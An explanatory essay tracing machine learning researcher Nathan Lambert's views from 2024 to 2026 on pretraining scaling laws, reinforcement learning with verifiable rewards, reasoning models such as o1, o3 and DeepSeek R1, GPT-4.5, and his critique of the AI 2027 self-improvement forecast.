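# Nathan Lambert's views on scaling, progress and AGI timelines

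## Up to November 2024: scaling laws and the reports of a wall

Nathan Lambert is a machine learning researcher who writes Interconnects, a newsletter about how companies and research groups train language models. According to AI Engineer's profile, he entered the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017 to study microelectromechanical systems, turned to AI, and completed a doctorate in 2022 on robotics and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). He writes in *Farewell Ai2* (2026) that he then worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and joined the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in October 2023. He led post-training for its Olmo models and left in June 2026. He is now executive director of Trillium Labs, a non-profit for open research on frontier AI, and the Interconnects "about" page lists paid advisory work for Mercor and Arcee AI. He builds and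 argues for open models, which anyone can download and study, partly because he fears that closed ones concentrate power.

Since 2024 Lambert has repeatedly addressed whether scaling has hit a wall, where progress in AI comes from, and whether AI will soon match human workers or begin to improve itself explosively. In 2024 the dispute was mostly about scaling.

### Training, test loss and scaling laws

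In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of building a language model, developers run a vast amount of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) well. Post-training covers everything after that. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) defines it as the set of techniques that make this text predictor useful for actual tasks. These techniques are fine-tuning on example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The term "post-training" came from OpenAI, which popularized it with GPT-4 in 2023.

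Test loss measures how badly a model predicts text that was not in its training data. The loss on a token is one bit if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and three bits if it gave it a probability of one eighth. Test loss is the average over all the tokens in the text.

A scaling law is an empirical formula that predicts test loss from the resources a developer spends on training. In a simple form it reads

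L(C) = L0 + a·C^(-b)

where C is training compute, L(C) is the predicted loss, and L0 is the loss that no amount of compute removes, since text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate the constants a and b from many training runs. The part of the loss above L0 is the reducible loss.

Even if the scaling law holds perfectly, returns diminish from the first run. If b = 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(-0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts the loss by about 21%, and halving it takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

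The formula describes a pattern researchers found in their data, which they can explain less well than its name suggests. The blogger Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, calls the idea behind it the foundation of the entire AI industry, but adds that in many cases practitioners know what works without understanding it well in theory.

### AGI as a term

Much of the excitement about scaling came from the belief that it would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *AGI is what you want it to be*, a post from April 2024, Lambert objected that no regulator or academic community controls the term, so people fit it to their own goals. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 in a discussion of automated military production. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, is a mathematical agent that maximises its ability to reach goals across many environments, and no real computer could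 run it. OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition had financial consequences, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft excluded AGI from Microsoft's licences and left OpenAI's board to decide when AGI had arrived. Given those terms, Lambert thought it silly that Microsoft's own researchers had described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete AGI.

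Lambert defined AGI literally, as an AI system that is generally useful. GPT-4 met that definition, so he wrote that AGI already existed. He traced the more demanding definitions to the culture of reinforcement learning, his own field, where researchers prize agency. He asked whether, if agency was all that was missing, GPT-5 would become AGI once somebody ran it in a simple loop. He expected that nobody would accept this and that people would change their definitions instead.

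Lambert did not think the popular tests for AGI settled the matter either. Steve Wozniak's requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, and Gary Marcus's requires it to assemble flat-pack furniture. Lambert thought both tested robotics much more than intelligence. He preferred Mustafa Suleyman's test, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million, though a reader replied that a system might pass it with one narrow trick, such as very fast trading.

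The history of the term "AGI" supports Lambert's view of it. Forecasts about AGI can still be meaningful, since a forecaster can name a test and a date, and Suleyman's test has a clear pass mark. Lambert's definition also suits his own purposes, because if AGI is already here, he can call predicting it a religion, as he did. His other reason for doubting "runaway AI" was the limit on electrical power. Mark Zuckerberg had said that a big data centre drew perhaps 150 megawatts and that nobody had yet built one of a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear plant. Lambert added that data was slowing progress too, and took OpenAI's hiring of experts in many fields as a sign of how much it needed specialised material.

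### Emergence as reliability

Lambert discussed the mathematics of scaling in *How scaling changes model behavior*, published on 9 October 2024. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had given a 70% chance that scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptics were right. Lambert accepted the numbers but not their link to AGI. He argued that if scaling works, the loss keeps going down, and that "the AGI part is fiction".

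Lambert was confident that loss would keep following the scaling curve for at least another couple of orders of magnitude. Labs can fit a curve to smaller or partial runs before they pay for a full one, and he assumed that the leading labs had done so. If the curve did bend, he expected it to bend gently. He was less precise about the exponent. He wrote that loss falls "with quadratic compute increase", which would mean four times the compute to halve it, but a reader objected that the relation should be quartic, which would mean sixteen times. Either way, as he put it, labs work harder and harder to lower the loss a bit more.

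Lambert explained why such small gains might be worth paying for by discussing emergent abilities, skills that seem to appear suddenly in a larger model. He proposed that they are often gains in robustness "rather than raw intelligence", and compared this to chip manufacturing. A chip passes through hundreds or thousands of steps in series, so tiny failure rates at each step compound. If each step succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, then all n steps succeed with probability p^n. Lambert calculated this for 1,000 steps at 99.9% and 99.99% reliability; the other values in the table are calculated with the same formula.

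| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

He argued that the same applies to a model writing a 1,000-token answer if most of those tokens have to be right. One more "nine" of reliability can make a seemingly impossible test look solved. The 100-step column is closer to the case of agents, which are models that carry out tasks through repeated actions. He expected agents to need tens to hundreds of steps and to start from a lower accuracy.

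Reliability is directly linked to test loss if it is treated as the probability that the model gives to the right token. Moving from 99.9% to 99.99% then lowers test loss by only about 0.0013 bits per token. Over 1,000 tokens this adds up to 1.3 bits, which multiplies the chance of a fully correct answer by about two and a half.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent. A reader of the post pointed out that a 1% error rate could come from random slips, from various steps that are too hard, or from one missing skill that causes repeated failures. Suppose that half of all 100-step tasks contain two steps that a model cannot do, and that it does everything else perfectly. Its average reliability per step is 99%, but it succeeds on 50% of tasks, rather than the 37% expected with independent errors, and fails the other half every time. A larger model would help with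 those tasks only if it gained the missing skill, which most people would call a new ability. The calculation also doesn't hold for a model that can notice and repair its own mistakes.

Lambert showed how a smooth improvement can look like a leap, but he offered no measurements and did not show that the leaps people had seen happened this way. He admitted that he expected the differences in behaviour between large and small models to be intractable to measure, leaving "intuition and analogy".

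Lambert expected better models to help agents, but he thought most of the gains would come from better systems and products. He also saw no numerical argument that larger models alone would lead to an intelligence explosion. He criticized *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series on the approach of superintelligence, mainly for the qualitative claims that accompanied its plots, writing, "I am far more worried about the storytelling than the math."

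### The November 2024 reports

A month later, The Information published *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows*, about OpenAI's next flagship model, code-named Orion. According to TechCrunch's summary of that report, *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024), employees who tested Orion found it better than OpenAI's existing models, but the improvement was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Orion might not be reliably better at coding. OpenAI had formed a team to find ways of improving its models as new training data ran short. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* opened by suggesting that language models had reached a ceiling, which goes well beyond the smaller improvement the testers reported.

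On 13 November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI* (2024) extended the story to three companies. Two anonymous sources said Orion had finished an initial round of training in September and had missed the performance OpenAI wanted. MacRumors' summary of the article, *AI Companies Reportedly Struggling to Improve Latest Models* (2024), singled out coding as a weak point. Three people told Bloomberg that Google's next version of Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic's timetable for Claude 3.5 Opus had also slipped, according to the text carried by NDTV. The reporters cited the difficulty of finding new, high-quality text written by people as one of the causes.

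Some insiders rejected the idea that the laws were failing. The Marketing AI Institute quoted a post of 10 November as an example of dissent from within OpenAI. Its author said that the traditional scaling laws for pretraining still applied, and that models such as o1 had added another kind of scaling, in the computation used to answer a question. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more careful. He called the laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on their continuing but wasn't certain, in a remark that Bloomberg used and Simon Willison (2024) excerpted.

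### "Scaling realities"

Lambert replied on 14 November with a short post, *Scaling realities*, arguing that both stories were true. Scaling still worked at a technical level, but users, especially average users, saw slower improvement. Scaling laws relate training compute to test loss, which need not track what people want from a model, so a lab can hit its predicted loss and still release a product that fails to impress users.

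Lambert based his claim that the scaling laws still held on hearsay: "Inside the labs, I've heard nothing to say that scaling laws are stopping." He worked at Ai2, not at any of the three companies, and he gave no names, figures or curves. Not hearing of a slowdown is weak evidence when companies guard their training results, and people at those companies have reasons to speak well of scaling. Bloomberg's sources were also anonymous, but its reporters said how many people had spoken and about which model.

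He then qualified the claim, writing that the curves were starting to bend slightly away from a straight line, but that by spending more "we're straightening them out". A slight bend need not mean the scaling law has failed. On logarithmic axes a pure power law is a straight line, but a law with a floor L0 flattens as the total loss gets near that floor. It is less clear how spending more would straighten the curves. More compute moves a lab further along its curve without changing the curve's shape. Spending on better data or training methods could move the lab to a curve with a different shape, but Lambert did not explain which kind of spending he meant.

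He named physical constraints as the biggest blockers, including the allocation of GPUs (the chips that train models), power supply and permits. Others were technical, such as combining training updates from several data centres or making more usable synthetic data, which is training text that models generate. He thought most of the blockers had nothing to do with the definition of a scaling law. This is a plausible account of why labs could not test the next order of magnitude sooner, and it continues his point about gigawatts from April. But it does not explain why Orion disappointed OpenAI, which already had the chips and power for that model and had completed a round of training. A shortage of good text would explain it better, because a lab without enough text cannot get the improvement that scaling laws predict, however many chips it owns.

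Lambert attributed the disappointment to people judging models by chat. GPT-3.5 had made chat compelling but buggy, GPT-4 had made ordinary chat, coding and mathematics workable, and he could not say what a better chat model would look like. When a model sounds smart, people assume it can do many things, so later models add reliability that users had already taken for granted. "Robustness is hard to get excited about," he wrote. OpenAI's talk of imminent AGI had made matters worse by leading the public to expect AGI as a chatbot, when the company was building systems of agents in which GPT-5 would be one part. He thought more specialised models were needed and saw o1 as an early example.

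This explanation works for casual conversation but much less well for code. A program is a long sequence in which small errors are fatal, so by Lambert's reasoning in October, a lower loss should have improved coding most visibly. Yet the reports singled out coding as a weakness. He could have answered that Orion was not yet a finished, post-trained product, or that its average loss had fallen without much improvement on code. Later research makes the second possibility more plausible. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) reports on 255 models, each trained with between 10^18 and 10^20 operations of compute, and tracks the gaps in their performance between kinds of test material. Performance on academic subjects converged as compute grew, whereas the gaps between regional dialects of English shifted with population size. Those models are tiny next to any commercial one, and the study does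 not measure usefulness to customers, but it does show that an average can hide uneven progress across kinds of text.

Lambert ended by describing what he called a capability overhang, meaning that existing models could already do many valuable things that nobody had discovered or turned into products. He said further scaling would make models "better" in a technical sense, but conceded that there was no way to know what that might make possible. He still expected investment to slow if OpenAI and its rivals had to change how they raised money.

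A loss curve for Orion clearly above its predicted path would have refuted the technical half of Lambert's case. Outsiders had no such curve, although OpenAI had published one for GPT-4 in a report that Lambert had cited a month earlier. A larger model that delighted ordinary users through scale alone would have counted against the other half. The overhang is the hardest part to test, because he didn't say when the new products should appear or how to measure their value.

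Separating loss from usefulness also weakened the case for Lambert's optimism. If loss can improve without making a model more useful, then a scaling law that holds is no reason in itself to expect better products. His confidence came largely from post-training, where he saw labs adding specific abilities very fast. He knew this work first-hand. That autumn his team at Ai2 released Tülu 3, which started from Meta's Llama 3 base model and aimed to beat Meta's own post-training of it.

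## December 2024 to October 2025: reasoning models and a new source of progress

Tülu 3 also included reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the training method behind much of Lambert's optimism the following year. RLVR rewards answers that pass an automatic check. The older kind of reinforcement learning for chatbots rewards answers that people prefer, and Lambert thought it mostly controlled a model's style.

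### How RLVR works

RLVR repeats a loop of four steps:

1. The developer picks a prompt with a checkable result, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a coding task with tests.
2. The model writes several answers to the prompt. Sampling is partly random, so the answers differ.
3. A program checks each final answer and assigns a reward, for example +1 if it is correct and -1 if it is wrong.
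4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the text of the better answers becomes more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 48 prompts with 16 answers each for most of its training updates. A correct answer earns a reward of +1 and a wrong one -1, and the algorithm scores each answer by subtracting the average reward for its prompt. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is -0.5, so a correct answer scores +1.5 and a wrong one -0.5. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. RLVR therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time.

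Latent Space's *The RLVR Revolution* (2025), a podcast episode with Lambert, credits the Tülu 3 paper with proposing RLVR. Khatri and colleagues trace later reasoning models to GRPO, an algorithm DeepSeek had published earlier in 2024.

Developers use RLVR to train reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. This takes more inference-time compute, the computation used to produce an answer. In his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert names two ways to use this compute, longer chains of reasoning and several attempts at the same question. If one attempt succeeds 20% of the time, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

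The extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify a correct one. For code, tests can do this. For a mathematics problem without an answer key, developers often take a majority vote, which works if the wrong attempts are spread over many different answers. If 30% of attempts make the same mistake and 20% are right, more attempts make the vote more likely to choose the mistake.

### Changing his mind about o1

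OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 with a plot showing that accuracy rose with the computation spent on answering. In *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, written days later, Lambert called this "an online search for the user". He guessed that o1 generated several candidates for each step of its reasoning, rated them and continued from there. He based this partly on the price. OpenAI charged as much per token as Anthropic had for Claude 3 Opus, although Lambert thought o1 was no bigger than GPT-4o, so he reasoned that the price had to cover computation that users didn't see. OpenAI's staff had said that o1 was a model and "not a system", but he suspected that this left something out.

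On 4 December he argued the opposite in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024). In his account, o1 writes one long chain of thought in a single pass. The search happens during training, when the model tries many lines of reasoning and reinforcement learning strengthens those that reach a correct answer. This doesn't require rewarding individual steps.

Lambert also had to explain OpenAI's plot, which seemed to require a way to set the amount of search. He proposed that OpenAI could have sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by length and plotted the accuracy of each group. He also drew evidence from his own work on Tülu 3. When the team kept running RLVR well past the point where it improved the model for general use, the model began to write phrases such as "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer.

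He had no inside information for either post. The December account was simpler, and he had seen a small version of the behaviour himself, but he presented it as a hypothesis, less firmly than the post's title suggests. He still expected OpenAI to use other language models to find errors in failed reasoning and suggest a better next step. A reader pointed out that OpenAI's description of o1 as a single model had led him to the simpler reading in September.

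### o3 and DeepSeek R1

OpenAI previewed o3 on 20 December 2024. In *OpenAI's o3* (2024), Lambert called it a step change. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems published the month before, o3 raised the best score from 2% to 25%. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, it scored 71.7%. On ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that people usually find easy, it scored 76% with a modest amount of computation and 87% with about 172 times as much, up from GPT-4o's 5%.

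ARC-AGI's creator, François Chollet, noted in an announcement quoted by Willison that o3 had trained on the benchmark's public training puzzles. He also speculated that o3 searched through possible chains of thought with the help of an evaluator. Lambert responded by estimating the length of each answer from its cost. He put the high setting at about $5,000 per puzzle, which would buy roughly 80 million tokens at o1's price of $60 per million, far too many for one chain. But OpenAI had sampled 1,024 answers to each puzzle, so each answer would be about 78,000 tokens long. ARC Prize's published token counts put the length at about 55,000. Both are plausible lengths for a single chain, so the cost can be explained without tree search, though the calculation doesn't rule it out.

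Lambert concluded that OpenAI had found a new way to improve its models as pretraining on internet text brought "fewer profitable benefits". He expected models like o3 to speed up AI research "dramatically".

The Chinese company DeepSeek then published a recipe. It released R1, an open reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, and Lambert described its training the next day in *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025). DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to its pretrained V3 model. R1-Zero reasoned well but sometimes switched languages mid-answer. DeepSeek then trained R1 in four stages:

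1. It fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand cleaned-up examples of reasoning from R1-Zero.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the gains levelled off. Most of the learning came from rewards for correct answers, with smaller rewards for keeping to the required format and to the language of the question.
3. It generated many answers, kept the good ones and fine-tuned on about 800,000 of them, of which 600,000 were reasoning problems and 200,000 general queries.
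4. It ran reinforcement learning again, mixing checkable problems with rewards based on human preferences.

DeepSeek didn't release its training data, which Lambert considered crucial. Nobody can tell from R1 how OpenAI built o1, but DeepSeek showed that reinforcement learning on final answers was enough to produce similar behaviour, which made Lambert's December account much more credible. DeepSeek's first attempt, R1-Zero, also took relatively little compute. Khatri and colleagues put its reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute DeepSeek had used for pretraining.

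### Would reasoning spread beyond mathematics and code?

On 28 January, Lambert argued in *Why reasoning models will generalize* that reasoning training, which needs answers that can be checked automatically, can also improve models on subjects without such checks. A language model keeps its knowledge in fixed parameters and produces one token at a time. Writing out its reasoning lets it handle a problem in small pieces, store intermediate results in the text and spend more computation on the tokens that matter. Because written reasoning suits the way language models work on any subject, he expected training that improves it to help on many subjects. He also argued, more practically, that reasoning training teaches a model to spend more computation on harder problems, which is useful everywhere.

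Lambert forecast that within three years reasoning models would be superhuman at tasks whose answers can be checked, such as code and mathematics. He also expected them to exceed the peak performance of ordinary models in many fields where answers can't be checked, though often at a higher price. He thought there would be ample evidence of generalization by the end of 2025.

His evidence was varied. OpenAI had used reasoning training, with a language model judging the answers, to make models follow its safety policies, and reported that the improvement carried over to unfamiliar situations. R1 led a leaderboard for creative writing and humour. It also ranked first on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge, for both accuracy and how well its stated confidence matched its results. Friends of his found o1-pro the most useful model for their daily work.

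Little of this evidence isolates the effect Lambert was arguing for. OpenAI trained directly on safety, with a less strict kind of check, so its result concerns extending the method to a new subject and provides little evidence about whether training on mathematics improves anything else. R1's third and fourth training stages included general material, which could explain its creative writing.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained two open models, one from the Qwen family and one from Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not everything else. The models have only 12 and 14 billion parameters, and a leading lab would train on far more subjects, but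 the result still counts against the idea that better reasoning in one field automatically carries over to others. Lambert's forecast could still come true if labs found ways to check answers in other fields, and he said that language models acting as judges would be crucial for that.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it more likely to use what it already knows. Cheng and colleagues often found that a trained model did better than the original on one attempt but solved fewer problems when both had 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a task the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised success on one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. They showed that a change in how often a model picks each of its existing strategies could explain both patterns. The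 distinction matters less to most users than it does in theory, because they see one answer, and a model that finds the right approach every time is far more useful to them than one that finds it once in a thousand tries.

### GPT-4.5 and the limits of size

While reasoning models improved, OpenAI released Orion, the model behind the November reports, as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. OpenAI called it "not a frontier model" in the first version of the model's safety document. Lambert replied in *GPT-4.5* that it was the biggest model the public had ever been able to test.

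OpenAI did not disclose the model's size. Lambert estimated that it had five times GPT-4's parameters and twice its training data, and so took about ten times the compute. He put the total at 5 to 7 trillion parameters, with about 600 billion active on any one token. Fortune (2025) reported outside estimates of 4 or 5 trillion. Lambert warned that his numbers had big error bars, and they are not quite consistent. Training compute depends on active parameters, and he gave GPT-4 about 200 billion of those, so his figures imply roughly six times the compute.

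GPT-4.5 made fewer factual errors than its predecessors, but it was middling at code and technical work. It cost $75 per million input tokens, compared with $2.50 for GPT-4o. Lambert said he almost owed readers an apology, because he had expected this round of scaling to bring obvious improvements before cost became a problem. In *Scaling realities* he had predicted that average users would see slower progress, but now he had trouble seeing the gains himself.

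Lambert still denied that scaling was dead and called GPT-4.5 "ahead of its time". DeepSeek's results suggested that reinforcement learning works better on bigger models, so GPT-4.5 might be more valuable as a base for reasoning models than as a chatbot. He thought that in as little as a year, most models in use could be as big as GPT-4.5 and also fast.

By June he was more negative about scaling. In *Some ideas for what comes next* (2025), he wrote that scaling, at least for what users need, "has largely fizzled out". He noted that Claude 4 cost the same as Claude 3.5, Google had not released an Ultra version of Gemini, and OpenAI had only "half released" GPT-4.5. He expected labs to introduce a new size of consumer model only every few years, if at all, and GPT-5 to scale mainly through inference-time compute. He reconsidered very large models in 2026.

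He now wrote that GPT-4.5 had taken about 100 times the compute of GPT-4, ten times his February estimate, and did not explain the change. The change matters a lot to his argument because a small improvement from ten times the compute is roughly what a scaling law predicts, while the same improvement from a hundred times would be a much worse return.

His forecast for GPT-5 held up better. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch did not expect the same drop with GPT-6. This is stronger evidence about what companies could afford to serve in 2025 than about what larger models can do.

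Lambert expected agents to keep improving quickly in the meantime. They often failed at long tasks because of a small, odd weakness, and a lab that noticed a step succeeding only 50% of the time could raise that to almost 99% by adding training data. He had made the same argument about reliability in October 2024, except that he then attributed the gains to a bigger model instead of post-training.

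### Sparse rewards and long tasks

Lambert did not expect RLVR to extend easily to every kind of work. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, also from June 2025, he distinguished between more training of the current kind, which he expected to keep improving models, and training on tasks that take hours or days to produce a result. At the time, models generated 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer during training. The harder tasks people had in mind, such as running scientific experiments, would take 1 million to 100 million tokens.

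Rewards on such tasks are sparse. The model may take thousands of actions before it receives a single score, and the algorithm has to determine which actions contributed to it. Each attempt also takes longer, so the model gets fewer of them, and a developer cannot run a laboratory experiment thousands of times in parallel as it can a coding test. Lambert was slightly pessimistic, partly because the problem reminded him of robotics, where training a system on the whole task at once was not the leading method.

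Lambert took OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that writes long reports from web sources, as a sign that labs had not solved this. From OpenAI's description, he inferred that the company had trained the model on shorter browsing and tool-use tasks and relied on prompting and longer runs to combine those skills. The best counterargument was that researchers had once expected mathematics and code to need rewards for every step, but simpler methods had succeeded. He acknowledged this but asked whether the simple methods would work at all on much longer tasks.

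He was even more doubtful about continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters as people use it. He thought it would take an unpredictable scientific breakthrough. He also did not want companies to offer it to the public, because a model that learned from each user's private conversations could become a far more powerful version of TikTok's feed.

Others thought even ordinary reinforcement learning would soon run short of easy gains. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that reinforcement learning gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour than pretraining. A pass-or-fail verdict provides at most one bit of information, however long the answer, whereas pretraining provides a correct token at every position. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) argued that most of the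 gains came from letting models think for longer, which users pay for with every answer.

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning could grow tenfold and still cost less than half as much as V3's pretraining. After another tenfold increase, it would cost almost four times as much as pretraining. Lambert said in ChinaTalk's *The AI Attention War* that OpenAI had already raised its reinforcement learning compute tenfold for o3, and that its researchers expected reinforcement learning to cost at least as much as pretraining.

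### The S-shaped curve

Labs about to spend that much needed a way to predict what they would get. Khatri and colleagues offered one in October 2025, after experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Lambert, whom they thank for comments on drafts, called it the first definitive paper on the subject in *How to scale RL* (2025). They fit this curve to a model's accuracy during training:

R(C) = R0 + (A - R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

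Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R0 is the starting accuracy and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. B is close to 2 for ScaleRL, the paper's best recipe. At B = 2, the model has made 10% of its gain at a third of Cmid, 50% at Cmid, 90% at three times Cmid and 99% at ten times Cmid. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

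The longest run in the paper used 100,000 GPU-hours to train a model with 8 billion parameters. The curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and accuracy levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, or perfect accuracy. Lambert wrote that the paper's fits used a quarter of the compute to predict the other three quarters, but the fit for this run used half.

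At high compute the S-curve simplifies to A - D/C^B, where D is a constant. This has the same form as the pretraining law, except that it rises toward a ceiling, A, instead of falling toward the floor L0. A pretraining law predicts test loss across models of different sizes, whereas the S-curve predicts one model's accuracy over a single course of training, measured on held-out problems of the same kind. That accuracy can never exceed 100%, and its ceiling depends on the model and the recipe. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A much larger model also overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute, which is consistent with Lambert's hopes for GPT-4.5.

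Lambert thought researchers learned less about the nature of language models from these curves than from pretraining laws. A lab uses a pretraining law to choose the size and data for a run it can afford only once. It uses an S-curve to decide which reinforcement-learning method to run for longer, so that it gets the most out of a model it already has. He noted that the paper did not examine how the choice of data or base model changes the result, and he wanted someone to repeat the work with other data.

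Cheng and colleagues did some of this a year later. They fit curves to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts held up well for mathematics, which the model was being trained on, but were much less reliable for coding and planning, which were not part of the training.

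## April to October 2025: the case against AI 2027 and near dates for AGI

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of how AI might automate its own development. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the group's material in a livelier style. Lambert replied on 30 April in *State of play of AI progress*, which he meant as a criticism of talk about AGI in general as much as of this forecast.

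### The scenario's argument

OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By March 2027 it has a superhuman coder and runs 200,000 copies of it, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This makes algorithmic progress only four times faster, because experiments still need time and computing power and people still choose which ones to run. OpenBrain then trains its models on research problems until, in September, they are better at AI research than any human, after which they improve themselves.

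In a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how much each milestone would speed up algorithmic progress, and how long human researchers would need to reach the next milestone without AI's help or more training compute.

| Milestone and date in the scenario | Ability | Speed-up | Human-only time to the next milestone (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, March 2027 | Does the best engineer's coding, faster and in many copies | 5x | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
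| Superhuman AI researcher, August 2027 | Does all of the best researcher's mental work, faster and in many copies | 25x | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, November 2027 | Far surpasses the best human researcher | 250x | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence, December 2027 | Far surpasses the best human at every mental task | 2,000x | none |

A 25x speed-up means a week of work with AI achieves as much as 25 weeks without it. At that rate, 19 years of human research would take about nine months. The forecast's simulation gives a median of about four months because the speed-up grows along the way.

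The 25x figure is mostly informed guesswork. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined making every researcher 30 times faster, which leaves each of them a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. They estimated that this shortage would cut the pace of work to 22%, reducing the gain from 30x to about 7x. They then added factors for extra copies and for raising everyone to the level of the best researcher, and reduced the result for the copies' lack of diversity, which gave 26x. The 22% came partly from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers. Their median answer was that a tenth of the compute would slow their work to 60% of its normal pace, and Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading labs. If that 40% were 20%, the first step would give less than 3x instead of 7x.

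Lambert described the forecast speed-up as going from 2x to 4x, then 100x and finally 1,000x. Neither *AI 2027* nor its supplement has that sequence, but he had the scale roughly right. *AI 2027* gives a speed-up of 1.5x in early 2026, 10x in June 2027 and 50x in September, and the supplement goes up to 2,000x. He was also right that the figures include the time experiments take. But they apply only to progress in algorithms, which Kokotajlo and colleagues consider about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so a 10x speed-up in algorithms makes overall progress only about five times faster.

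### Benchmarks and breadth

Lambert began with the charts on which AI systems go from failing a test to solving it within 18 months. He argued that labs treat popular benchmarks as training goals. They can't train on the test questions, but they pay thousands to millions of dollars for new data that looks practically identical. A steep curve therefore shows that a lab reached a target it chose, and is little evidence of progress in abilities the lab wasn't training. He wrote that capabilities in the areas people measure "aren't accelerating, they're continuing".

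This is a good reason to be careful with benchmark charts, but it does little to weaken the scenario. OpenBrain needs models that are good at AI research, and if labs can reach most of the targets they train for, they can choose AI research as a target.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks a rapid software-driven explosion is likely, replied at length in a comment on Lambert's post. He considered the scenario aggressive but plausible. He thought it didn't conflict with the argument about benchmarks or with Lambert's second argument, that AI is becoming broad instead of superhuman in one field.

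Lambert's example for the second argument was AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that far surpassed people at Go but only had to deal with the game itself. Software engineering and AI research are open-ended and much harder to score. He expected AI to become 95% reliable at many things that worked 1% to 5% of the time in 2025, but not to cause "seismic shifts in the nature of certain domains", such as software.

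He also cited the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. As evidence, he quoted the claim that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak support, since patent counts also depend on law and business habits. Lambert admitted that the case might be extreme. His own version was that systems such as o3 depend on search, code execution and other tools, and that each added layer reduces the effect of any one improvement.

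Greenblatt dismissed this second argument too quickly, because an intelligence explosion would stop if research became harder fast enough. But Kokotajlo and Lifland had already assumed a steep rise in difficulty, which is why the time humans would need without AI rises from 4 years to 19 and then 95 in their model. AI labour grows even faster. If the second step were five times as hard, it would take about a year and a half instead of four months, which is still very fast. Lambert therefore needed to show that the model's speed-ups were too large.

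### Data work and research taste

Lambert argued from his own experience of training models that research could accelerate as much as AI 2027 requires only if it were "entirely bottlenecked by compute efficiency and implementation difficulty". In practice, researchers look through data, build up intuitions and launch large training runs on a hunch. His team on Tülu 3 found that a small synthetic dataset for following instructions also improved mathematics and reasoning, which he called a lucky find that no one could have reached by steady optimization. AI systems are good at improving a narrow score through rapid trial and error. He thought this would make models a bit better but would not give anyone the idea of training GPT-3, or of scaling up reinforcement learning to get o1.

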